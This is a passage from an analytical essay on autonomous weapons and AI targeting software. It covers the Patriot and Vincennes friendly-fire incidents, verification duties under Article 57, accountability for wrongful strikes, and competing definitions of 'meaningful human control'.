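The participants were representative of the public in their countries, not of soldiers, and none of them had to decide with a missile approaching or a commander waiting. They also already had their knowledge of AI before the experiment, so it doesn't establish that a short course would make a sceptical recruit overconfident, though it does give a reason to check for that.

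The Army came closer to combat conditions when it tested new Patriot software on a unit it had trained in 2005 and 2006. The software was meant to correct faults from the Iraq war, and the battalion had an additional command post with a fuller picture of the airspace. Hawley, who took part as an evaluator, reports that friendly-fire incidents, and the conditions that lead to them, were "still all-too-frequent". He gives no count, and there was no comparison group. The soldiers had also completed their training events without reaching the required standard, so the test is poor evidence of what a well-prepared crew could do. It does suggest that an army can fund a fix for a known checking problem and still put poorly prepared people at the consoles.

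### Remedies

The easiest changes are to the display. After the Vincennes accident, the investigators recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the IFF query follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted an indication of whether a contact was climbing or descending. These changes address errors the crew made, but they would not have helped the Patriot crew, whose screen clearly displayed a missile that did not exist. Software that proposes buildings as targets could similarly show the age of the intelligence beside each one, which might have prompted someone to question the school in Minab as a target.

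Training could let crews practice not firing. The Vincennes investigators proposed flying some target drones along airliner routes during live missile exercises, and the Defense Science Board, quoted by Hawley, wanted Patriot simulations with "unbriefed surprises". Both ideas seem right for crews who have mostly rehearsed real attacks, but armies have found them hard to sustain. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that a Navy investigation blamed a series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* also describes some of the causes as systemic.

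A second reviewer can help a great deal or not at all, depending on whether they have new evidence. In the invented example, suppose a second person with fresh evidence checks the 875 targets that the careful team approved, and again catches 80% of the errors and rejects 5% of the sound targets. Wrong approvals fall from 20 to four, or about 0.5% of approvals, but the check takes another 440 hours and rejects about 43 more sound targets. If the second reviewer has the same evidence and the same blind spots as the first, all 20 wrong approvals remain. The F/A-18 accident was close to that case. A second reviewer should therefore have a different source of information and preferably reach a view before hearing the first reviewer's.

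The Vincennes accident also shows how easily a second opinion can get lost. Two men on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, thought the aircraft was an Iranian pilgrimage flight. They said they had told their tactical officer, who did not remember hearing it.

A cap on each reviewer's workload would protect the time for each decision. At 30 minutes a case, one reviewer can handle 16 targets in an eight-hour day, so an army that wanted 1,000 decisions a day would have to find enough reviewers or accept fewer targets. The cap would remove much of the speed that armies buy the software for, and commanders under pressure would be tempted to raise it. A cap can't work for a missile-defence crew, because the enemy decides how many missiles arrive, but commanders can relieve the crew of other jobs. On Vincennes, the air-warfare adviser was also handling radio traffic, and the investigators recommended that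 whoever held his post should not have that second job.

Some of the best remedies act before a target reaches the reviewer, so they don't require anyone to notice a mistake within a minute. Tighter classification criteria might have kept the Tornado from appearing as a missile, and the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft.

### People also err without machines

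Defenders of automation can reply that people also make deadly mistakes without software. On 23 March 2003, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on US Marines at Nasiriyah. The US Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) attributes the incident to poor communications and a changing battle plan, and reports that the pilots acted appropriately on the information they had. More recently, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* described another possible case, in which six Americans ejected safely.

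The Vincennes accident supports this reply more strongly than either, because the people there made an error that the machine had not. Patriot's automation also had benefits. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or casualties. Slowing every launch would have put those areas at greater risk. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks call for a largely automatic design, but wanted operators to have more control, since the war in Iraq had involved few missiles and very many friendly aircraft.

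A list of human mistakes can't show whether people or machines make fewer of them without error rates for both on the same task. Errors also differ in how far they spread. A tired pilot's misjudgement usually affects one attack, whereas an overly broad criterion can cause errors in every battery that uses the same software, and crews who all trust it will not correct one another. Armies could measure how much their reviewers help by inserting known false targets into the queue during exercises and counting how many they reject.

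## What the law of war requires, and who answers for errors

Armies must do everything feasible to verify their targets, whether people or software proposed them. This duty comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The same duty exists in customary law, so it also binds states that never joined the treaty, including the United States.

Attackers must make every feasible check that a target is military, but an attacker who does so and is still wrong has not broken the rule. As Sari recounts, negotiators rejected a draft requiring attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military, because Britain considered that an unrealistic absolute standard. Switzerland and Austria argued at the time that only senior commands could carry out such checks, but the British military manual extends the responsibility to individual soldiers who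 open fire on their own initiative.

### Four steps of verification

Article 57 does not spell out what verification involves, but Sari identifies at least four steps. The attacker has to gather information, assess its reliability, classify the target under the law, and confirm that the weapon is about to hit the target they classified. An attack can go wrong at any of these steps. In Minab, if the reporting is right, American staff correctly classified a Revolutionary Guard compound as a military objective but failed to check whether it still was one. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, including a target on an approved list does not fulfil the duty to verify it unless current intelligence supports the listing.

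The last step concerns a particular object rather than a category. Sari bases this on the treaty's wording, military manuals and court judgments. The Norwegian manual requires soldiers who plan an attack on a person to locate "the right person". Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, tried to justify attacks in Sarajevo by the character of the zones where they took place. UN judges rejected this argument and looked at who the targets were in specific incidents.

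The table shows who carries out each step with the Harpy and with Sari's hypothetical bomb that searches for artillery by its appearance.

| Step | Harpy | Bomb that searches by appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Staff before launch, then the munition's radar seeker | Staff before launch, then the bomb's camera |
| Assess its reliability | People set the threshold; the munition compares signals with its library | People set the threshold; the software compares objects with learned images |
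| Characterise the target in law | People, before launch, for all hostile radars | People, before launch, for all enemy artillery |
| Confirm this object | The munition, just before it dives | The software, which must then track the object until impact |

Nobody can finish the last step at launch, because the weapon has not yet found a particular radar or gun. The commander can establish that hostile radars are lawful targets, but cannot establish that a signal the munition detects two hours later will come from one. Sari concludes that the duty continues after launch and that the weapon carries out the rest of it.

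States also differ on how sure an attacker must be. The Norwegian manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while the French and Spanish manuals require reasonable certainty. In the earlier example of a weapon that searches for rocket launchers, 32% of its matches were correct in an area with 2,000 civilian vehicles, which fails the Norwegian test. With 500 civilian vehicles, 66% were correct, which passes the Norwegian test, though few people would call that reasonable certainty.

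### The Red Cross's position

The ICRC holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot hand that judgement to a machine, although a machine may perform technical tasks. Since nobody has to intervene after an autonomous weapon is activated, people must make the judgement beforehand. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. It finds support in a protocol on mines, which applies several rules when soldiers lay a mine rather than when it explodes.

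Whoever activates the weapon must ensure that every strike it might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time until it stops operating. They also have to allow for foreseeable changes, such as families fleeing along a road. Nobody could do this for a weapon that roams a city for hours. The ICRC therefore wants to limit the area and duration of use, cap the number of strikes, and allow these weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

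The limit on targets would permit attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. Other objects become military objectives through their use, purpose or location, and can quickly become civilian again. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that has transported soldiers but is carrying only civilians by the time of the strike.

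The ICRC says existing law rules out some uses. If a commander activates a weapon against troop carriers where she should expect civilian vehicles to trigger it, she is launching an indiscriminate attack. The same is true if she does not know what else might trigger it.

### Sari's objections, and some replies

Sari argues that technical and legal tasks cannot be fully separated. A munition that compares a signal with its library is doing some of the information gathering and assessment that Article 57 requires. But the ICRC holds that people must still judge whether the machine's process is good enough for the attack to be lawful. A commander can make that judgment for a type of seeker in a given area without examining each signal herself.

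A more serious objection is that verification concerns a particular object, and none has been selected when the weapon is activated. A defender of the ICRC could reply that if everything able to trigger the weapon is a lawful target, it does not matter which one the weapon strikes. This reply works for a radar seeker with a good library of target signals, used where no other signals resemble them. It fails once a lorry could match the target profile, because the lorry must then be distinguished from a launcher, and only the weapon can do that after launch.

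In his article for the Lieber Institute, Sari also accuses the ICRC of inconsistency. The ICRC says that armies may not classify objects as military in advance, and that they must keep collecting information during an attack as far as feasible. Sari argues that if the attack begins at activation, the machine must be the one collecting it. But he leaves out that the ICRC accepts advance classification "to some extent" for objects that are military by nature, the only objects it would let these weapons attack. The ICRC also wants a person to supervise the weapon and be able to stop it. Sari's objection still applies to weapons that operate beyond human contact, which the ICRC would allow if they can destroy or disable themselves.

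Sari acknowledges that other lawyers defend human judgement on different grounds. Sadjad Soltanzadeh argues that people logically cannot delegate the obligation to obey the law to a machine, however capable it is. Damian Copeland points to words in the treaty, such as "recognise" and "doubt", that seem to presuppose a human mind. Sari replies that the rule only requires giving civilians the benefit of the doubt, and that a weapon does this if it holds fire below a set level of confidence. But if the target profile doesn't account for children's bicycles tied to a lorry's roof, software can still match the lorry with high confidence, even though a person who noticed the bicycles would have reason for doubt.

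If people had to make every legal judgement before launch, but one of them could only be made later, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not. Laurent Gisel, an ICRC official, stressed in August that the organisation was not calling for a ban on all autonomous weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026).

Sari would instead ask whether a machine can perform each step well enough. If people can feasibly do it more reliably, he says, Article 57 normally requires them to. But he would let a capable machine carry out all four steps if the military benefit of relying on it outweighed the likely humanitarian harm. This seems reasonable for a ship under missile attack, because the enemy sets the pace, but an army hunting for artillery can often decide how quickly to act. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that deliberately shortens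 the time for checking targets cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. The ICRC similarly says that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an army from a precaution that another weapon would have made feasible.

### A radar beside a hospital

Suppose an air force sends a radar-hunting munition into an area with ten sites where an enemy's mobile radar might be. Nine are in empty fields, where a strike would harm no civilians. The tenth is beside a hospital, and a strike there would probably kill 20 patients and staff. The munition never mistakes anything else for a hostile radar.

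Even if the weapon recognizes radars perfectly, the proportionality rule prohibits the attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive. If the radar is equally likely to be at any site, a strike kills two civilians on average, and a commander might accept two deaths to destroy an important radar. Both the ICRC and Sari would reject averaging across the sites. The ICRC requires every possible strike to be proportionate, including the one beside the hospital. Sari holds that the rule applies only once the weapon has selected a radar, when the expected number of deaths is either zero or 20.

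Under the ICRC's approach, the commander must solve the problem before launch. She could exclude the tenth site, or launch only when she knows the radar is elsewhere and cannot reach the hospital before the search ends. If the radar crew needs an hour to move there, she could safely launch a 20-minute search but not one lasting the Harpy's reported nine hours.

Sari gives armies three options for complying with the law after launch. The munition can refer the decision to a person when it finds a radar, but this takes time and a working link. Its software could weigh civilian deaths against the military advantage, but lawyers widely agree that current systems cannot do this. Or it can abort whenever a strike would put civilians or civilian objects at risk. A seeker that picks up only radar signals cannot detect a hospital, so someone would have to program the hospital's location in advance,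 which amounts to the ICRC's exclusion zone.

The two approaches differ more if a relief organisation opens a field hospital beside one of the other sites an hour after launch. The ICRC would ask whether the commander should have foreseen such a change when she chose so long a search. Sari holds that the duty to take precautions continues after launch, so the army needs a way to update or recall the munition. If the munition is out of contact, nobody can act on that duty, and a short search probably protects the new hospital better.

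According to the ICRC, if the munition is part of a larger attack on an air-defence system, the commander may judge the value of destroying each radar in light of the whole attack, which could justify more civilian harm. The ICRC says she must also count foreseeable indirect harm, so a strike that cuts the hospital's electricity may be disproportionate even if the explosion hurts nobody.

An exclusion zone also gives the enemy a reason to park radars beside hospitals. The law forbids armies from using hospitals as shields, but patients keep their protection even if an army does so.

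### Reviewing a weapon before adopting it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires states that have joined the protocol to determine, before they adopt a new weapon, whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. According to the ICRC, the reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected uses. A weapon fails if users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. An attack with a weapon that has passed review can still be unlawful.

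Reviewers can test an artillery shell by firing samples and measuring where they land. Recognition software is harder to test because its errors depend on what it encounters. To be 95% confident that it mistakes fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target, testers would have to show it about 3,000 different civilian vehicles with no false matches. Those vehicles would also have to resemble the ones in the area where the army later fights. Human Rights Watch notes that formal methods and simulations can assess AI systems only partially, and that the systems' opacity makes evaluation harder.

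The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again if a modification affects how it selects or attacks targets. A manufacturer that retrained its recognition software every month could therefore trigger 12 reviews a year. Each would require fresh tests, because retraining can introduce new errors while removing old ones. Testers could reuse the same 3,000 vehicles, but the software might gradually become good at the test rather than at recognising vehicles in general. This process is poorly suited to a war like the one in Ukraine, where Russia has reportedly trained the V2U's software while using the drone in combat.

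If the software keeps learning after launch, the version that attacks is not the one the reviewers tested. The ICRC considers a weapon likely to be indiscriminate by nature if learning makes its effects unpredictable, and it has similar concerns about swarms that develop behaviour nobody anticipated. The organisation Article 36 proposes keeping the software fixed during a mission. This would avoid the problem of learning after launch, but developers would still have to submit each update for review.

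Each state reviews its own weapons, and governments disagree about what limits the existing law imposes. The ICRC considers these reviews essential but does not think they can replace internationally agreed rules.

### Who answers for a wrong strike

If a soldier deliberately shoots a civilian, a court can try the soldier. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that when one of these weapons kills a civilian, there may be nobody whom a court could fairly punish. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). It runs roughly as follows:

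1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly take the blame for the wrongful deaths it causes.
2. Its programmers cannot, if they disclosed its limits or it learned to do things they did not intend.
3. The commander cannot, because he neither chose the victim nor could have predicted the weapon's choice.
4. The machine cannot, because it is impossible to punish it.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so armies should not use such weapons.

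Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) bases its legal argument about accountability on victims' right to a remedy. It argues that prosecutors would struggle to convict operators for the unpredictable actions of a machine they cannot understand, and that civil claims against programmers and developers face legal obstacles, resulting in what it calls an "accountability gap".

The third premise is the weakest. A commander who launches a weapon without being able to predict what it will attack has already done something wrong, which the ICRC compares to firing blind. If the weapon is predictable, the commander knew roughly what it would attack and can answer for that. The Harpy is closer to a predictable weapon than to the much more independent machines Sparrow had in mind.

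The harder cases are accidents in which everyone took reasonable care. Suppose thorough tests have shown a very low false-match rate and the commander keeps the weapon away from known traffic, but it still hits a family's car. Perhaps nobody has committed a crime. The same can be true when a shell falls short because of a defect nobody could have found, and most people do not conclude that artillery is impermissible. Sparrow's first premise seems too strong unless wrongful deaths caused by a machine's choice differ morally from other accidents.

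A commander's own decision to launch an autonomous weapon is a better basis for a charge than command responsibility, the doctrine that supporters of these weapons often cite. A court could ask what he knew about the weapon and the area, and whether he ignored an obvious risk. Under command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes by subordinates that he should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly because a machine is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

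A state can be responsible for an unlawful strike even if no individual is guilty. It is responsible for the actions of its armed forces, including their use of machines, and may owe compensation. Under the June 2026 draft from the Geneva talks, as Sari reports, responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", which makes it harder for a government to blame the software. But victims often cannot sue a foreign government, and compensation does not satisfy people like Sparrow, who want a person to take the blame.

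Both sides argue mainly from principle. The Minab strike suggests that a lack of accountability can have political causes, since a person had probably approved the attack and the American government had still not directly accepted blame months later. Machine records can sometimes help investigators, as when the Aegis tapes from USS Vincennes contradicted the crew's reports that the airliner was descending. An attack drone, however, may destroy its own records when it explodes.

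### Weapons that target people

The ICRC and Human Rights Watch both want a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's main legal argument is that people can gain protection within seconds, in ways a target profile is unlikely to capture. Some states regard a white flag as a surrender, others only as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor like one preparing to fire. A civilian who steals weapons from a base may be a lawful target if he is helping the enemy, but not if he wants to keep or sell them, and no sensor can measure his motive.

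The ICRC adds that armies using such weapons in large numbers might violate the rule against fighting in a way that leaves no survivors if the weapons could not recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers. Its case rests mainly on reasoning about what sensors can do and on the precedent that states banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. Better recognition could weaken this argument, although it is hard to see how a machine could reliably infer motives.

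The dignity argument would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine cannot understand the value of a human life, and that using an algorithm to select people to kill reduces them to data points. Pope Leo XIV argued in May 2026 that delegating decisions about force to machines undermines the basis for justifying any war, according to *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog.

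One objection to the dignity argument is that an artillery shell does not understand human life either, and the gunner may never know whom it killed. Supporters of a ban can reply that the gunner at least decides to fire at that place and time, and can hesitate. But if soldiers would kill ten civilians in an operation and a machine only five, supporters would have to justify the five additional deaths. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that people also violate rights, sometimes egregiously, but points out that people, unlike machines, can understand and obey the rules. Experiments cannot settle this disagreement, because it concerns whether it is wrong in itself for a machine to select a person as a target.

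The ICRC also worries that once armies develop such weapons, armed groups or criminals might get them. Police forces might too, even though human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The ICRC says a ban would work best before anyone develops the weapons, and cites the treaty that banned blinding lasers before any army had fielded them. If the unconfirmed account of Ukraine's "Terminator mode" test is true, it may already be too late to ban autonomous weapons before they are developed.

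### The argument that autonomy protects civilians

The United States has argued in Geneva that more autonomy can reduce civilian harm, including in a 2018 working paper, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. It argued that munitions can disable themselves if they do not find a target, software can alert commanders to nearby civilians and better predict the effects of a strike, and automatic targeting can make attacks more accurate. An uncrewed vehicle can hold fire where frightened soldiers might shoot, because no one dies if the vehicle is lost.

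These mechanisms are plausible, but the American paper does not compare civilian deaths from autonomous and human-controlled attacks in similar conditions. A speaker reported 11 years without collateral damage, apparently for C-RAM, but that record is weak evidence of how safely autonomous weapons would attack vehicles in a town. Human Rights Watch's claim that machines will probably never interpret people as well as people do is only a prediction, and software has improved at many tasks that once seemed to require a person.

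A ban on using autonomous weapons to target people would preserve many of the benefits described in the American paper, since they come from better information, weapons that deactivate themselves, or more accurate attacks on military objects. The ban would matter most if machines became better than soldiers at distinguishing fighters from civilians, because it would then prevent armies from using the safer method.

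Article 57 could also support the use of autonomous weapons in some attacks. It requires attackers to take feasible precautions when choosing weapons to avoid or minimise civilian harm. If reliable tests showed that an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians than the available alternatives, a commander would have a legal reason to choose it. The ICRC argues from the same rule that a commander may have to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene.

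## What "meaningful human control" means

International humanitarian law does not specify how much control a person must have over an attack. McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, infers from it that people must be able to intervene enough to meet whatever legal duties they have in the operation. Lawyers who disagree about those duties will therefore disagree about how much control is needed. Campaigners first used the phrase "meaningful human control" to address this problem, and philosophers, computer scientists and military analysts have since defined it in quite different ways.

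### From a British promise to four conditions

In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had written in a doctrine note that it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to one that fires using its own sensors. The ministry considered this legal if the system could properly assess the rules of war. Both statements can be true, because someone always decides where to send the drone and what it should look for.

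In *Killer Robots* (2013), the paper that introduced the phrase, Article 36 replied that setting such parameters is clearly not enough. It asked Britain to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, which had three requirements. The operator must have adequate information, including why the system suggested a particular object. The operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

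Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, begin with two arrangements that they expect most people to reject. In one, a machine applies force without any human control. In the other, a person presses a "fire" button when a computer tells him to, without understanding what is going on. They propose four conditions for doing better:

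- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It behaves as expected, fails safely, and lets its users find out what it is doing and why.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome she wants, how the weapon works, and the place where it will operate.
- A person starts the weapon while her information is still relevant, and someone or something can intervene in time.
- People are accountable to a certain standard, including those who produced the weapon and those who supplied the information.

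In a companion paper for Article 36 (2016), Moyes adds "judgement" to the third condition, so the person has to assess the attack as well as start it. Roff and Moyes say "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and they allow another system to intervene.

Moyes sees control as a matter of degree because it shrinks as the area or duration of a search grows. Someone still has to decide how much is sufficient. Roff later wrote in an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that "meaningful human control" never required physical control over the weapon. She understands human control broadly, as the structures people create to manage the conduct of war.

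### What the operator must know and do

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, start from the weapons that militaries already use. They compare two people who depend entirely on machines for their information. One sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button every time a light comes on. The other is a fighter pilot who launches a missile at an enemy aircraft too far away to see. The pilot has control because she knows what the missile does, what else might be in the area and why she is firing, and can judge whether the shot is lawful.

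The paper derives three components of meaningful human control from such cases. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Third, designers have built and tested the weapon, and trainers have prepared its operators, so that people can control its use effectively. None of these components requires an operator to be able to recall the weapon. The Center for a New American Security, the think tank that published the paper, told diplomats in Geneva that it was describing existing practice. CNAS (2015) took no position on whether states should adopt the concept.

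Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics, starts from psychology instead. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, distinguishes slow deliberation from fast, automatic reasoning, which jumps to conclusions and ignores missing evidence. Someone reasoning quickly may take a man firing a rifle for an enemy, when a look around would reveal that he is shooting at a wolf that hunts his goats. Stress or a deadline disrupts deliberation, so Sharkey ranks weapons by how much room they leave for it:

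1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. This is the ideal.
2. Software lists targets and a person chooses among them. This could be acceptable if she has the time and attention to deliberate.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it. This is unacceptable.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack. This is unacceptable.
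5. Software selects a target and attacks without a person. This is unacceptable.

A person can refuse a target at both levels 2 and 3, but the difference between the levels can affect accuracy. Sharkey cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings with software for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it became significantly less accurate. Sharkey worries that people at level 2 may also simply accept the top target if the software ranks its list. Even at level 1, he requires the person to have full awareness of the target area and a way to stop the attack quickly.

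### Control without a person at the controls

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) examines when people are responsible for what a machine does on their behalf. It draws on a theory of free will in which a person is responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. It treats the weapon as part of that process and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

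They call the first condition tracking. The whole system of people and machines must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. If the presence of children is a reason to hold fire, the system must hold fire when children are there, and it must do so across many possible situations. A good record is not enough. They describe image software that correctly told wolves from huskies in its photographs, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

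The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects. In one example, nobody meets both requirements. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training with it.

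Merel Ekelhof doubts that meaningful human control lies with any one person. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she complains that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". The ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018) questions the expectation that a mission flown by a crewed aircraft meets the standard because the pilot operates the weapon directly. Many people help to choose a planned target before the pilot takes off, so any control is spread across an organisation, and the person who releases the bomb may hold only a small part of it. Ekelhof concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe what people do in an attack.

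### Four cases

The accounts are easiest to compare on particular attacks:

- A pilot identifies an enemy fighter by radar and fires a homing missile that she cannot recall.
- A crew launches a radar-hunting munition such as the Harpy to search an area for hours, out of contact.
- A warship's crew switches a gun such as Phalanx to automatic, and a supervisor can stop it.
- An officer has 20 seconds to approve each name on a list that software produced, and sees no other evidence.

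The table gives each account's answer to whether people have meaningful control.

| Account | Homing missile | Radar-hunting munition | Ship's gun on automatic | List approved in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Yes | Only for a short search of a well-understood area | Yes, if the crew knows the surroundings and limits the time | No |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes | Yes, if the crew knows enough about the area and the weapon | Yes | No, unless other people properly checked the names |
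| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Yes, if the pilot understands the missile | Perhaps in empty country; no if a radar may be beside a hospital | Yes in open ocean; doubtful in a busy strait | Usually no, but perhaps yes if commanders knowingly accepted the errors |
| Sharkey | No, because nobody can abort the attack | No (level 5) | No (level 4) | No (level 3) |
| Ekelhof | Probably, through the rules of engagement and the pilot | Probably, if planners checked the target type, area and timing | Probably, through the rules for switching it on and the supervisor | No, if nobody in the organisation checked the names |

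The writers state only some of these verdicts themselves. Horowitz and Scharre approve the missile and automatic defences, and Sharkey rejects levels 3 to 5. The rest come from applying each writer's conditions to the case, and the writer might apply them differently. Ekelhof sets no threshold for sufficient control, so her row mostly indicates where she would look for control.

### Why the accounts disagree

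Only Sharkey would rule out the homing missile, because he requires a way to abort an attack. Horowitz and Scharre object that people have used weapons they could not call back since the first thrown rock, and that commanders have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the catapult. They argue that a standard that excludes nearly every weapon in history cannot show what is new about autonomy. The objection seems right for a missile that flies for a minute, but much weaker for a munition that searches for hours. Moyes more sensibly argues that the longer a weapon operates by itself, the more people need to be able to intervene.

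The radar-hunting munition also raises the question of what people must control. In 2014, UNIDIR's *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward* listed weapon systems, their critical functions and individual attacks as candidates. Roff and Moyes choose individual attacks. They read the duty of precaution, which falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", as requiring human judgement at the tactical level for each attack. On their reading, a general's approval of a campaign does not meet this requirement, and a weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a new human order. Roorda considers control sufficient if commanders follow a proper targeting procedure before launch.

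Roff and Moyes worry that armies could get around human control by stretching the word "attack". Suppose an army releases 50 munitions over a province for a day and calls the whole operation one attack. A single approval then covers 50 strikes on objects that nobody has seen, in places the commander may know little about. They want a requirement of human control to prevent this. But they concede that one attack may involve several strikes, and that nobody has settled how far apart the targets may be or how long an attack may last. Their standard therefore depends on a term almost as open to interpretation as "meaningful".

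Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control without being near the attack in time or space, but they reject his confidence in procedure. A rule can require a general to understand a weapon's software, how vulnerable the weapon is to tampering, how it behaves around civilians and whether her staff can switch it off, but the rule cannot ensure that she does.

The argument about the ship's gun is partly about whether existing practice is a good benchmark. Horowitz and Scharre note that at least 30 countries have automatic defences of this kind, which have raised few legal questions in decades of use. They say a definition that excludes such uncontroversial weapons is impractical. Article 36 was warier in 2013. It accepted that crews can understand what triggers a ship's defences and control when and where they operate, but warned of a gradual slide towards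 more autonomy if nobody defined how much understanding and control was necessary.

In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and Scharre approve of the category of weapon that Patriot belongs to, but its crews were poorly trained and could see little of the wider airspace, so they arguably failed two of the three components. Approving a type of weapon is therefore not enough, because the same weapon can be under control with one crew but not another. Sharkey cites the same accidents as evidence that quick vetoes do not work, but two accidents are too few to support that conclusion.

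Approving the list in seconds counts against meaningful control on all five accounts, and it resembles the button-pressing that Roff and Moyes use as a starting point. The tracking condition allows a surprising exception. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They say she is in meaningful control, since she understands the weapon and it does what she wants. By the same reasoning, commanders who knew that a tenth of the names were wrong, and accepted this for speed, might be in control of the resulting deaths.

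This result makes more sense given that the two philosophers want to know whom to hold responsible, and a commander who knowingly accepts such errors is a good candidate. They say explicitly that control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. Campaigners usually want meaningful human control to protect civilians as well, which requires a separate rule about which reasons commanders may act on.

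### The official phrases

The United States requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording calls for judgement but does not clearly call for control. A commander who thinks carefully before launching a Harpy has exercised judgement, but may have no control over the weapon afterwards. Someone who presses a button when a light comes on has physical control over the shot without exercising any judgement. The word "levels" also suggests that the amount of judgement can vary between weapons. The Pentagon's directive sets further requirements, such as realistic testing, training, time limits and clear procedures for switching functions on and off, but it does not specify what a person must judge or how soon before the strike.

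The rolling text, the successive drafts from the Geneva talks, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a background paper by the chair with the same words in its title. This phrase is stronger because it requires both judgement and control, so a thoughtful launch followed by hours without contact might not be enough. "Context-appropriate" sensibly allows a crew under missile attack to do less checking than one hunting for trucks. But the phrase does not specify whether the army using the weapon should decide what each context requires.

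The report the Geneva experts finished in 2026 also refers to both "control" and "human judgment", according to Türkiye's statement in an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record. Türkiye said it understands neither term to create a legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law, or to require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also insisted that weapons may act by themselves within limits a person has authorised, for instance to navigate or protect themselves.

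In the same session, the chair distinguished between a class of targets and a particular formation that people have identified, much as the American definition does. On this reading, the Harpy falls within the report's scope. Being in scope does not settle whether its crew has enough control, and a state that shares Türkiye's understanding could say that the law requires only a careful decision before launch.

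Türkiye's statement also indicates why some states resist the word "control". They fear that it will add a new duty to existing law, or that others will read it as a demand for someone to operate the weapon throughout. The fear has some basis. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish people who see meaningful human control as a way to comply with existing law from those who want it as a new principle alongside distinction and proportionality. On the second view, a weapon could comply with every current rule and still be illegal. Sharkey's version would prohibit many weapons that armies own. Moyes also suspects a less principled motive, that diplomats are anxious about formulas that did not come from states.

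Others have welcomed the word "control". The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems international law and meaningful human control* reports that Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks at an early meeting in Geneva. A UN researcher quoted by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven preferred "control" because "judgment" seemed more passive. By 2025, eleven European states, including Germany and Norway, had submitted a paper on the "human element", a term that avoids choosing between "control" and "judgment". In *Box I* (2025), Stop Killer Robots still asked for meaningful human control "in the use of force", which is broader than the 2013 wording about individual attacks.

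States have agreed on less than any of these phrases might suggest. One principle they endorsed in 2019 is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that the consensus goes no further.

### Whether the phrase is too vague

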